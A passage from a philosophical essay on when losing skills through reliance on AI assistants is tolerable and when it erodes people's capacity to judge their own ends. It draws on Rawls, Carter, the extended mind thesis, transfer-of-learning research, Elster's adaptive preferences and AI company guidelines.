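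He will have to judge partly by values the assistant has influenced, but he can still read what he wrote to friends two years ago, ask his wife whether he seems happier, or go back to the choir for a month. These checks work because the assistant has not shaped everything he cares about or everyone he trusts. If he also took its advice on his marriage, friendships and work, he would have fewer independent ways to tell whether it had changed him for the worse.

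An influence is also bad if it makes people less able to reconsider, even if they approve of the influence. Parents who teach a child that doubt is a sin may love her and believe it themselves, but they make it harder for her ever to judge what they taught her. An assistant that gives its opinion, explains the best objection to it and asks what she thinks would leave her freer to make up her own mind than her parents do.

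## Why the line is hard to draw

Someone who can no longer tell good reasons from bad ones on any subject has lost part of their agency, while someone who has forgotten long division has not. Most of what people might lose by relying on AI assistants falls between these two cases. Six difficulties make these losses hard to classify, and some cast more doubt on the distinction than others.

### Capacities come in degrees

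The ability to weigh reasons comes in degrees, with no natural point at which a person has enough of it. If a test scored this ability from 0 to 100 and a philosopher set the minimum for agency at 40, a person who scored 41 would count as governing her own life and one who scored 39 would not, though they would be almost equally good at weighing reasons. And if losing one point is always tolerable, a person who starts at 80 can lose 41 points one at a time and end up below the minimum.

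The problem of the arbitrary minimum also arises in the debate about why people are equals. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, holds that society owes equal justice to anyone who can have a conception of her own good and a sense of justice, which is a normally effective desire to act on fair principles. People have these capacities to different degrees, but Rawls argues that this doesn't entitle them to different amounts of justice, because equality can rest on a "range property", which a thing has just by falling within a certain range. All points inside a circle, for example, are equally inside it, however near they are to the centre. Likewise, everyone who reaches the minimum has the same claim to basic liberties, including an equal vote, although someone with an exceptional gift for impartial judgement may make a good judge.

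Critics can ask why anyone should attend to the range but ignore the differences within it. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, Carter (2011) answers that respecting people means treating them as "opaque", paying attention only to their outward features as agents. *Basic Equality Revisited* (Carter, 2021) explains that this involves not acting on assessments of people's basic capacities for agency once those capacities are above a minimum. For example, a registrar may check that a couple understand what marriage is, but should not then find out which of them reasons better.

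Christopher Nathan objected that such a view would forbid many ordinary judgements about other people's abilities. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, replies by distinguishing two versions. In one, only the state must treat people as opaque. In the other, individuals must too, but only for basic capacities, so a teacher could presumably still mark an essay.

The wider version would protect people whose judgement has declined but is still above the minimum. Suppose a bank learned from a customer's chat records that she reasons less well than she did five years ago, and wanted her son to approve her transfers. The bank would be ranking her below other capable adults because of a difference that should not affect her standing.

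But the range property concerns what other people owe a person. A customer deciding how much of her thinking to hand over faces a different question, and whether she stands at 80 or 45 matters a great deal to her. Rawls and Carter give no reason to think that a decline is harmless if it stays above the minimum.

Agency also lacks the exact edge that a circle has. Rawls concedes that the required minimum "may often prove troublesome", and thinks people should settle it within particular moral problems, where the facts may suggest an answer. Doctors do something similar when they require patients to show more understanding for riskier decisions. Even a vague line can separate the clear cases on either side of it.

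To deal with small losses, a person has to judge the habit as well as its latest instance. One cigarette is very unlikely to cause cancer, but that doesn't justify smoking for thirty years. Losses of judgement may also speed up. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, argues on conceptual grounds, without measurements, that each successful delegation can remove another occasion for learning how to govern delegation. If so, someone who has already lost some judgement is more likely to lose more, and has a reason to stop long before she nears the minimum.

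### Skills that may support a capacity

People can do without many skills, but using some of those skills may be how they build or keep a capacity they need. Yao distinguishes three claims that debates about AI and education tend to conflate. The first is that a task has become unnecessary for most people, as grinding grain has. The second is that a skill has become less worth teaching. The third is that the practice that used to form a capacity no longer matters, because people can get the product without the practice.

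The third claim is much stronger than the other two. If an AI system can write student essays, the world may not need students to write them, but it never had much need for the essays themselves. Yao would ask whether writing them only produced essays or also taught students what counts as evidence and when to resist a result. For instance, a doctor may no longer calculate every dose by hand, but she needs to understand enough to notice when a number is clinically implausible.

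Whether a skill supports a capacity therefore depends on how far practice at one thing improves people at another. Psychologists call this transfer of learning, and have studied it for more than a century. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, and found that the practice helped much less with other shapes and sizes. They concluded that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two tasks share elements.

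Later research has mostly confirmed that transfer between very different tasks is rare. In 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported on a student who practised memorising strings of digits for about twenty months. He went from seven digits to 79, partly by treating them as running times, but he could remember only about six letters. In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess, music and memory training and found little or no benefit for general mental ability in the best-controlled experiments.

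People can also have the knowledge they need and fail to notice that it applies. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people solve this on their own. About 30% solved it after reading a story about a general who divides his army and attacks a fortress along several roads, and about 75% did once the researchers told them to use the story.

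Some education improves reasoning outside the classroom. Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett (1988) found that two years of graduate study in psychology made students much better at statistical reasoning about everyday problems, while graduate study in chemistry did not. Philip Abrami and colleagues (2015) pooled 341 results on teaching critical thinking and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations. Teaching that used discussion and realistic problems tended to work well. The successful programmes had students practise the reasoning they were supposed to learn, using varied material.

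There is little reason to think that long division ever made anyone better at judging their friends, so someone who has forgotten it has probably not lost any of that judgement. Some tools do leave their users with a related skill. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies points out that expert abacus users can sometimes calculate without one by picturing the beads, whereas using a calculator leaves no such ability. But in a three-year randomised trial in India, published by David Barner and colleagues in 2016, children who learned the mental abacus improved at arithmetic and not in general abilities such as working memory. This weakens the claim that a hard task must be good for the mind because it is hard.

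Most of this research tests whether gaining one ability improves another, rather than whether losing the first would damage the second. People may need the first ability to develop the second but not to keep it. For example, someone who learned to judge arguments by writing essays may still judge them well after twenty years without writing one.

The findings on transfer also raise a more serious doubt. If abilities transfer so little, people may have no general capacity to weigh reasons, only separate abilities to weigh reasons about money, illness, friends and so on. There would then be no sharp contrast between a skill and a capacity, and a capacity that AI assistance must preserve would have to mean being able to judge well enough across the matters that shape a person's life.

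That weaker contrast is enough to keep the distinction, but it changes what people have to practise. A man who hands over every decision about work, money and love can't maintain his judgement by doing crosswords or arguing about football. The research suggests that if he wants to be able to judge what his life is for, he should sometimes make that judgement himself.

### If the assistant is part of the mind

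Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. The notebook guides his actions the way memory guides hers, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason why it should matter that the information is outside his skull.

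If they are right, a person whose assistant weighs reasons for her may have lost nothing. She would only have moved an ability from one part of her mind to another. Clark and Chalmers don't think that every tool counts, however, and they identify four features that make Otto's case so clear:

- He uses the notebook constantly, and rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting it.
- He can get the information directly and without difficulty.
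- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

"The Extended Mind" (1998) lists four conditions for counting information stored outside the head as one of a person's beliefs: the person regularly relies on it, can easily access it, automatically trusts it and has consciously endorsed it in the past. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth is necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled at using them and trusting.

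Many users of AI assistants now fit that description. A person who consults one on her phone all day meets the first condition and probably the second, although the company that runs it can change its answers overnight. The fourth condition is harder to meet because she can't have endorsed an argument that the assistant has only just produced, though she may have endorsed the food preferences she dictated last year.

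Failing that condition may not settle the matter. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in Clark and Chalmers's case. The first is that an outside process, such as the working of a calculator someone always carries, can be part of her thinking. The second, more contentious, is that particular beliefs can lie outside her brain. An assistant that weighs reasons is more like the calculator than the notebook. For processes, Clark and Chalmers mainly require reliable coupling, meaning that the tool is generally there when its user needs it. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) puts work with generative AI in a category of its own, between what a person creates by her own direction and what an extended process does for her.

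The third condition causes the most trouble for anyone who uses the extended mind to dismiss worries about AI. It implies that the more automatically a user accepts an assistant's conclusions, the stronger the case for counting the assistant as part of her mind. But Shaw and Nave call this automatic acceptance cognitive surrender, so meeting the condition would be a sign of the problem the argument is supposed to remove.

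Perhaps it is too strict to require that a memory be trusted automatically before it counts as part of someone's mind. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* imagines a healthy man, Dotto, who is always right about people's names but never trusts the names that come to mind. Under this requirement, Dotto's own memory for names would not be part of his mind. Without it, someone who questions her AI assistant might still count the assistant as part of her mind, while also continuing to use her own judgement.

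Even if an assistant is part of its user's mind, she may not govern her own life. A smoker's craving is part of his mind, and it can still override his judgement about whether to smoke. Agency depends on whether the person can judge what the assistant produces, whether or not the assistant counts as part of her mind. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark describes building hybrid thinking systems as part of our basic nature. He may well be right, but people have always built some of these systems well and others badly.

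The extended mind thesis can also make some harms look worse. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. On this view, a company that secretly changed an assistant to favour its advertisers would be tampering with the minds of the people who depend on the assistant.

According to *Smart Moral Technologies and Anti-Intellectualism about Abilities* (2025), a reply to their paper, Gloria Andrada and Adam Carter focus on anti-intellectualism about know-how, the view that a person knows how to do something because she is able to do it intentionally. Intellectualists hold that she must instead know some fact. Suppose a man uses a translation program to write good letters in Polish to his mother-in-law. An anti-intellectualist may have to grant that he knows how to write them, since he succeeds whenever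 he intends to. An intellectualist can ask whether he knows the relevant facts about Polish.

According to the reply, Andrada and Carter list general questions about how any ability relates to the technology connected with it, how to evaluate that relationship and what anyone can know about it. Their paper also implicitly raises questions about social and cultural setting, according to the reply, which includes a discussion of technologies meant to improve people morally.

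A person may have an ability that depends on technology and still lack a required capacity. A manager might treat her staff fairly whenever her assistant advises her. If being able to treat people fairly only means getting fair results, she has that ability. But she intends only to follow the assistant, and would still follow it if its advice became unfair, so she can enforce fair rules without being able to judge whether a rule is fair.

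A person can have the capacity to judge even if she needs some help to use it, just as a short-sighted woman who needs glasses to read can still read. She nearly always has her glasses on, and she notices at once when they stop working. Aylsworth and Castro make a similar concession about writing when they accept that students who lose the skill may "functionally maintain" it with a chatbot on their phones. A fair test of a capacity should allow aids that a person can count on, provided she would notice if they failed. But noticing that an aid to judging ends has failed already takes much of the capacity to judge ends.

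### Losses that matter when everyone suffers them

A man who can't understand a planning decision can still run his own life, and his neighbours can object to the decision without him. If hardly anyone in the town could understand one, the council could build almost anything it liked. Someone who considered the residents one at a time would class each loss as tolerable and miss the harm to all of them. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* avoids this mistake by treating democratic skills as a separate category.

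Showing that it would be bad if everyone lost a skill doesn't show that each person must keep it. If everyone forgot how to farm, people would starve, but a librarian has no duty to learn farming, because societies divide skills among their members. Similarly, as long as enough residents can follow planning decisions, it seems that any one of them may leave that to the others.

This reply works better for farming because farmers are paid for what they produce. When food runs short, its price rises and more people have a reason to produce it. A resident who reads planning decisions usually earns nothing for doing so, and his neighbours share the benefit if he finds a mistake, so he has little reason to keep up the ability even when too few others have it. Vaccination presents a similar problem, since each unvaccinated person adds little to the risk of an outbreak, but many together add a lot.

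Yao argues that keeping a few experts would not be enough. In one of the paper's examples, an applicant receives a clear and formally correct decision from a public agency but can't reach anyone who can explain why the agency framed the rule as it did. An expert who understands the rule doesn't help her if she can't get an explanation. Yao compares delegating judgement with electing representatives. Citizens can leave lawmaking to others without losing their agency, but a country whose citizens could no longer understand, criticise or replace their representatives would be a democracy only in name.

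For Yao, how much people must understand depends on their role. Some can build AI systems and others can interpret them, while teachers, caseworkers and lawyers keep enough independent judgement not to simply approve whatever a system produces. People affected by a decision need a "practical right to understand", meaning usable ways to get reasons, remedies and changes. They can use these only if they can recognise that a decision has wronged them and say why.

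AI assistants might also increase the number of people who can take part in local decisions. A shift worker who has never had time to read a 90-page planning report can ask for its main points and the deadline for objections, and an immigrant can read the report in her first language. Whether a town ends up with more or fewer capable citizens depends on how many people learn from such help and how many stop paying attention because of it.

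A resident who can't follow a planning decision is still autonomous, and his loss doesn't become a loss of agency just because many others share it. How many people must keep the ability depends on the place. If one retired accountant is the only person in a village who reads the parish budget, losing her ability to understand it may matter more than a thousand people in a large city losing theirs.

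### Children have not yet formed the capacities

A manager who lets an assistant settle every quarrel among her staff may get out of practice, but she can compare its advice with what she remembers of the many quarrels she has settled herself. A seven-year-old who asks an assistant to settle every playground quarrel has no such experience to draw on, and may never learn to settle quarrels himself.

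The philosopher Joel Feinberg explained in 1980 how someone can wrong a child by taking away something the child can't yet use. A two-month-old baby can't use her right to walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would already have violated it, because she would never be able to use it. Feinberg calls such rights "rights-in-trust", which adults hold for the child until she is old enough to exercise them. Together they make up what he calls her right to an open future.

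One of Feinberg's cases is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which Amish parents wanted to take their children out of school at about fourteen, two years earlier than the law allowed. The US Supreme Court sided with the parents, mainly on grounds of religious freedom. Feinberg insisted that the children also had an interest at stake. They would one day have to decide whether to live as Amish adults, and an education that prepared them only for that life might leave them with effectively no choice.

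*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* argues against some uses of AI partly on the basis of this right. Rawls's theory supports a similar conclusion. He gives children the full protection of justice because they have the potential for moral personality, which people ordinarily realise in time. If growing up with an AI assistant made that less likely, protecting the potential would require protecting the practice through which children realise it.

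Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that nobody can keep every future open for a child. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day gives up the chance to become a gymnast, and one who tries a different activity every month may never become good at any of them. If the right to an open future covered every skill a child might one day want, schools would have to teach even skills that few people now use, such as celestial navigation and shorthand.

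A child's right to an open future is more plausible if it protects the ability to choose among futures rather than the largest possible number of them. Parents may let a boy grow up without shorthand, since he can learn it at thirty if he wants to, but not without the ability to ask himself what he wants or to notice that someone is flattering him. Without those abilities, he could not make good use of any future they had left open.

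It is harder to decide which everyday skills children need in order to develop judgement. Adults can often give up a skill that helped them develop it, but a child may still need that skill. No study has yet followed children who grew up with an assistant, and the research on transfer suggests that practice in one area won't make up for missing it in another. Until there is better evidence, adults have a reason to let children argue, plan, choose and make mistakes in many parts of life, even where an assistant would do better.

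The risk that AI will weaken children's skills does not justify keeping them away from it. Yao notes that AI can expand agency when it provides patient tutoring or supports disabled users. A girl with severe dyslexia, for example, may learn far more history if an assistant reads to her. Refusing her this help because it might weaken her reading could take away more of her future options than it protects.

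### When a person cannot see the loss or does not mind it

A decline in judgement is harder to notice than a loss of smell, because a person has to use the same judgement to detect it. In a 1999 study, Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave students tests of humour, logic and grammar. Those in the lowest quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but thought they were at about the 62nd. Other researchers have since shown that chance errors in the test scores could produce part of this pattern, so it is uncertain how much poor judgement keeps people from recognising it in themselves.

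AI assistance might also keep a person from noticing a lost capacity. Yao points out that the first signs of the loss may look like improvement, because the essays and reports get better. The loss appears only when somebody has to defend a claim or repair a mistake. A man whose assistant writes clear emails and plans sensible holidays might go for years without having to do either.

He may also come to prefer his situation. The philosopher Jon Elster studied such changes in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference. Because the fox can't have the grapes, a process he doesn't notice or control makes them seem less attractive.

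Elster distinguishes this from other kinds of adjustment. A person may deliberately train herself to want what she can get, as a runner with a bad knee might teach herself to enjoy swimming. Elster calls this character planning and considers it compatible with autonomy. People also learn from experience, as when someone who dreamed of living in the country tries it and finds it dull. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when circumstances change. If a branch sank within the fox's reach, he might well want the grapes again, but the person who was bored in the country would not want to go back just because a cottage became available.

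Suppose a retired surveyor has let an assistant decide nearly everything for four years, including how to divide his estate. When his daughter suggests that he think about his will himself, he says he never liked that sort of thing and is happier without it. If he has always found such questions tedious, this may just be what he is like. But if he says so because thinking about them has become too difficult, he is like the fox in the fable, who decided that the grapes were sour because he couldn't reach them.

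Drawing on Elster's contrast, the daughter could test this by asking her father to work through some smaller decisions with her for a few weeks, then asking again how he feels about the will. If he becomes interested in it once the thinking gets easier, his earlier preference was probably adaptive. The test isn't conclusive, because practice may create a new taste as well as restore an old one, and he might refuse to take part.

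People can also misuse the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss anyone who is content with a life they disapprove of. Many people wisely stop wanting things they can no longer do as they get older. Carter's opacity respect helps restrain this misuse. While the surveyor is above the minimum, his daughter may argue with him, but she should not take over his affairs because she thinks his judgement has become worse than hers.

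A person's satisfaction is good evidence about the quality of her life but weaker evidence that she still governs it, because someone who had lost the ability to question her arrangements might report the same satisfaction. The line between tolerable and intolerable losses still exists, since a person can fall below the minimum capacity for judgement whether or not anyone notices.

### False, vague or relative?

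The argument from the extended mind comes closest to showing that there is no important difference between losing the power to judge one's ends and losing something one would merely like to have, but it fails. It implies that a person who has moved her judgement into an assistant still has it, yet a process can be part of someone's mind without being governed by her judgement.

The distinction is vague, since no exact point marks where a weak capacity becomes too weak. It also depends on the person and her setting, much as an adequate diet does. Everyone needs enough energy and protein, but a newborn, a marathon runner and a woman of eighty need different meals to get them. Malnutrition is still real even though adequate diets differ. Similarly, rational agency requires the same few powers in everyone, but the skills a person needs to exercise them depend on her age, her work, the tools she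 can count on and what the people around her can do.

Which capacities a person needs depends on her setting, but she still needs her own judgement about her ends, because her setting is one of the things she has to judge. She needs that judgement to decide, for example, that she would rather live among people who argue with her. This answers the objection that if a setting can make long division unnecessary, an assistant good enough at judging people's ends might make their own judgement unnecessary too.

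## When a loss is tolerable

A loss is tolerable if a person may permissibly accept it for the sake of what she gains. She needs the power to judge her own ends to assess any such bargain, but she can consider trading most other abilities. Philosophers and AI companies have proposed several conditions for doing so acceptably:

- she can still judge the results the tool gives her;
- she can count on having the tool;
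- she could regain the skill if she needed it;
- what she gains is worth what she loses;
- she would endorse her reliance on the tool if she thought it over;
- her loss puts nobody else at risk.

Few losses meet all six conditions. Some are necessary, so a loss that fails any of these is unacceptable, while the others only count in a loss's favour.

### What people gain when they let skills go

The philosopher Kevin Vallier argues in *On the Noble Uses of AI* that some loss of mental skill is acceptable and can even do people good. Mathematicians let machines do their arithmetic, which frees them to attempt harder problems. In 1976 a computer helped them prove, by checking more cases than anyone could by hand, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ.

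Following Mill and Aristotle, Vallier ranks reasoning, imagination and moral feeling above other activities, and he accepts offloading tasks to AI only if it preserves the capacities for them. People may hand over tedious work that needs no judgement, but they should keep the ability to evaluate, choose and reason through hard cases. They should also be able to contest what an assistant tells them, understand how it reached its conclusions, and stop using it.

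Vallier compares two patients with the same diagnosis. One asks an AI system which treatment to have and follows its answer. She can't evaluate the advice or catch a mistake, and she doesn't know what to ask her doctor. The other patient reads research reports that the AI finds for her and takes a list of questions to her appointment. The doctor still makes the decision, but this patient has practised weighing the options. She may become slower at reading dense medical papers, which Vallier considers an acceptable loss for what she gains.

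His requirement that people understand how an assistant reached its conclusions is too strict. Even the second patient doesn't meet it, since she can't see why the AI picked those reports, and Hardwig's patient couldn't follow his cardiologist's reasoning either. A more realistic requirement is that a person can tell whether relying on the tool serves her purposes, either by noticing its failures herself or by asking somebody independent who can. This is necessary because if nobody could tell whether the tool was working, nobody could say what people had gained in return for the lost skill.

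A tolerable loss must also bring some gain, though the gain need not be noble. Vallier hopes people will spend the time AI saves them on higher things, and admits some will waste it. A nurse who lets an assistant write her routine emails and spends the extra half-hour watching television has still gained something she wanted and lost little.

The Cosmos Institute, which supports people who build AI, published Vallier's essay on its blog. Another essay there, *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?*, also accepts that people give up some abilities to machines, but ranks technologies by how much deliberation they leave to the user. Some technologies extend what the user can already do, some arrange her options, some imitate her judgement by offering ready-made answers, and some act in her place. A language model can do all of these, so the ranking applies more to how a tool is used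 than to the tool itself. The institute worries most about technology that acts for people. People learn to deliberate through practice, and someone who never deliberates may still have the status of an autonomous person but lack the habits of one.

Vallier's example of a bad exchange is Air France flight 447. Over the Atlantic in 2009, ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots let the aircraft stall and kept its nose up, and all 228 people on board died. Vallier blames skills lost through disuse. French investigators reported in 2011 that the two co-pilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, which suggests that they had never fully acquired the skill.

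Vallier also says that automation has made flying far safer, so passengers are better off with autopilots despite such accidents. But this doesn't make the pilots' lack of skill acceptable, because airlines could have kept the autopilots and trained pilots to fly without them. To decide whether a gain is worth a loss, one should compare how a person uses a tool with better ways of using it, as well as with having no tool.

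### Skills that nobody needs any more

Carlo Ludovico Cordasco's *No, AI won't deskill students* goes further than Vallier. When the University of Chicago announced that it would give all its students and staff access to Claude, critics feared that students would never learn to write or think. Cordasco replies that deskilling is a problem only when people lose a capacity they still need. Students still need the skill for any task AI does badly, and those who hand in its mistakes will get poor marks until they learn to catch them. If AI does a task reliably, students no longer need the skill, so losing it does them no harm.

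He recognises that a student may discover that they still need a skill only when it is too late to learn it. He blames this on teachers who give good marks to fluent but empty work, as some did long before AI. He admits that AI makes this weakness severe, because students can now produce such work with almost no effort.

Better marking would help students, but most adults who use AI have nobody to mark their work. A man who lets an assistant talk him into a bad business partnership may not realise it was a mistake for years, and by then he may blame something else. Mistakes give people a reason to keep a skill only if they discover the mistakes fairly soon and can trace them to lacking that skill.

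Cordasco also acknowledges that people value skills for independence, for the pleasure of being good at something and for their ties to a craft. If so, people can lose something they value when they lose a skill that AI has made unnecessary, like the novelist who missed writing her own sentences. Reliable output makes a skill unnecessary only if the output is all that people wanted from the skill. A reader of Cordasco's essay replied that a machine for lifting heavy weights doesn't remove the benefit of lifting them yourself.

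Cordasco rejects the objection that students can't judge work they could never have produced, because he thinks producing and judging are separate skills. Football coaches are often mediocre players, and a good editor may be unable to write a novel. He argues that producing work is one way of learning to judge it, but that students could also learn by judging a machine's work while a teacher corrects them.

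His examples show that people can judge better than they produce, but not that they can judge what they have never tried to produce, since most coaches have played football and most editors write well enough. Research on learning from solved problems partly supports him. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that students who had studied worked algebra problems later solved similar ones faster, and with fewer errors, than students who had practised solving them. But the advantage did not extend to problems with a different structure. Shen and Tamkin's results count against him, since they suggest that programmers learn to find errors by making their own. Cordasco's method may suit some subjects, but teachers should test it before they rely on it.

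Cordasco would protect some early stages of learning, when certain habits form most easily, and would have a few people, such as surgeons and pilots, keep skills for emergencies that leave no time to learn. Otherwise he favours more offloading, and thinks anyone who wants to preserve a skill should have to show why. That rule is reasonable for long division but bad for the abilities people use to judge their goals, because someone who has lost those abilities is least able to explain why they were worth preserving.

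### If the machines stopped

Teachers used to tell children to learn arithmetic because they wouldn't always have a calculator. Aylsworth and Castro note that this proved false, since nearly everyone now has one on their phone, and they think chatbots are becoming just as easy to reach. They call the attitude behind the warning "intellectual survivalism". Most people can't grow their own food or build a house, and a school that prepared students for an apocalypse would waste time they could spend on subjects that matter more to their lives.

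By contrast, *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* uses the example of an electromagnetic pulse, which could disable electronics over a large area. As a reason to prepare for disaster, the argument can be criticised as survivalist. A pulse that disabled every AI assistant would probably also stop water pumps and hospital equipment. People would then need to know how to purify water more urgently than how to write essays unaided, yet nobody regards knowing how to purify water as a condition of autonomy.

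Suppose every assistant stopped working tonight but everything else carried on as usual. A woman who had lost the skills of navigating and writing letters would be slow and annoyed in the morning, but she could decide which skills to relearn, whom to ask for help and what to leave undone. Someone who had let an assistant set all her goals might not know where to start. She would have lost part of her agency even if the assistants had kept working, though she might never have discovered it.

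Less dramatic failures are more likely. A company can raise its prices, withdraw a model or change how it answers. Employers can forbid their staff to use a model. Aylsworth and Castro mention that many large firms, including Amazon, Apple and Samsung, have restricted ChatGPT, mostly to protect private or confidential information. Such failures are usually only inconvenient, because people have time to find another tool or do without.

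Dependable access therefore counts in favour of accepting a loss, but it isn't always necessary. A tourist may let her French lapse even if her translation app often fails, provided that a failure only makes it harder to chat over dinner. Dependable access becomes necessary when losing it would do serious harm before anyone could relearn the skill or find help. If nobody can guarantee that access, some people need to keep the skill. The US Naval Academy, for example, had stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars but resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might attack the electronic systems that ships use to find their position.

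### Relearning a skill and protecting other people

People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that he memorised lists of syllables faster if he had learned them before. An adult who has let her algebra lapse can expect to pick some of it up again more quickly than a student who never learned any.

A skill is safer to give up if it can be regained, especially for someone who doesn't know whether she will miss it. But a loss doesn't have to be reversible to be tolerable, either. A retired accountant needn't mind if he can never again add a column of figures as fast as he did at thirty.

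A person can accept a loss for herself, but not on behalf of people who depend on her. Some risk to others is acceptable, since everyone who drives a car creates some. But she must not expose them to a serious risk that they haven't accepted and that she or her employer could reasonably prevent. For example, a bus driver with poor eyesight can't justify driving without his glasses by saying that he doesn't mind blurred vision.

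### What AI companies say they want to preserve

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says that reliance is acceptable if a person "would endorse on reflection" relying on Claude in that way. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can supply it unless she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, or Claude can reasonably infer that relying on Claude isn't in her interest. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

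The *Model Spec* (2025) is OpenAI's corresponding document for its models. The October 2025 edition, which OpenAI has since revised, describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers. The company aims to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to adapt the tool to their needs, as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom".

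In these passages OpenAI uses "autonomy" mainly for the freedom to decide what to do with the tool. A person could have all of that freedom and still lose the ability to judge the tool's output. Anthropic's standard comes closer to protecting that ability, because it requires that the user approve, on reflection, of her dependence. Both documents describe what the companies intend, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave that way.

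The endorsement standard has the advantage of letting each person, rather than the assistant, decide which skills are worth having. A carpenter who wants a web page for his business can have one without a programming lesson, while an apprentice programmer can ask for hints.

It is harder to judge whether people would endorse a habit of relying on AI than whether they would endorse a single request for help. A student might endorse getting help with each of thirty problem sheets but be dismayed to learn that she had not solved a problem herself all term. An assistant that considers each request separately would miss this. The assistant also has to guess what she would think on reflection, since most people who want an answer don't stop to reflect on their dependence.

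People may also endorse a habit because they don't know how it affects them. The Turkish students who copied answers from GPT Base did not think they had learned any less. Worse, the habit may have weakened the judgement people need to evaluate it, or led them to adapt their preferences to what they can still do. Charles Ess draws a comparison with Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which people are content without freedom because they have forgotten, or never learned, what autonomy is.

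So the standard needs to require more than a user's sincere report that she is content. She should know roughly how the habit affects her abilities, consider the habit as a whole, and still be able to judge it. An assistant could help by asking her. After writing her tenth letter to her landlord, it might ask whether she would like to draft the next one herself and get its comments. If she said no, it could keep writing the letters. Her answer would be better evidence of what she endorses than the assistant's guess, though still poor evidence if she could no longer judge the habit.

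Endorsement counts in favour of accepting a loss, but it can't excuse a serious risk to others. It also isn't always necessary. A man who feels ashamed of using a calculator, because his father took pride in doing sums by hand, has done nothing wrong by using one. Endorsement matters more for what companies may do. If a company encourages people to rely on its assistant in ways they would reject if they understood the effects, it takes advantage of them, even when the skill they lose is minor.

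### Four cases

The table applies the six conditions to the lasting loss of three skills and to a student who never writes the essays that would teach him to argue.

| Condition | Necessary? | Mental arithmetic | Wayfinding | A doctor's diagnostic skill | A student's argued essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can judge the results | Yes | Yes, if she can estimate | Usually | No, if she can't spot the AI's mistakes | No |
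| Dependable access | Only if a failure would do sudden, serious harm | Yes | In towns, less so in mountains | Usually, but failures can be dangerous | Yes |
| Can regain the skill | No | Yes | Probably | Perhaps, with retraining | He has nothing to regain |
| Gain is worth the loss | Yes | Yes | Usually | Only if patients do better overall | No |
| Would endorse it on reflection | No, but companies should not encourage reliance without it | Probably | Probably | Perhaps | He can't yet judge |
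| No serious, preventable risk to others | Yes | Usually met | Usually met | Not met | Usually met |

For most adults, losing mental arithmetic meets every condition, provided they keep enough number sense to notice an absurd answer. Research on calculators in schools is fairly reassuring about children too. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that using calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally improved average pupils' arithmetic on paper. But in the fourth grade, when children are about nine, sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies in 2003 and found that calculators did not hinder mathematical skills, and improved them when pupils could also use calculators in tests.

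These findings support using calculators while teaching arithmetic, but they don't show that schools could stop teaching it. Pupils who never learned to calculate might not develop the number sense they need to use a calculator safely.

The evidence on wayfinding is more worrying, though weaker. Schulzrinne (2025), in *Smartphones Already Diminished Humans’ Navigation and Social Skills*, treats the decline in navigation skills as established. In 2008 Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had 66 people find their way on foot through an unfamiliar area. Those using GPS walked further and stopped more often than those who used paper maps or had first been shown the route. They also drew less accurate maps afterwards than those who had been shown the route. But this shows that they learned less about the area, not that they lost an ability they already had.

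In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported tests of 50 regular drivers. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply. Thirteen people are too few to settle the matter, and because the drivers chose how much to use GPS, something else may explain the difference.

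Even if GPS weakens people's sense of direction, most can tolerate the loss because they still choose where to go and can ask a passer-by if the phone dies. Keeping an exceptional sense of direction may also have a drawback. In 2011 Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire found that a part of the brain involved in spatial memory had grown in trainee London cab drivers who qualified, but that these drivers were relatively bad at remembering a complicated drawing. A mountain guide needs wayfinding more than most people do, because a flat battery could endanger everyone she is leading.

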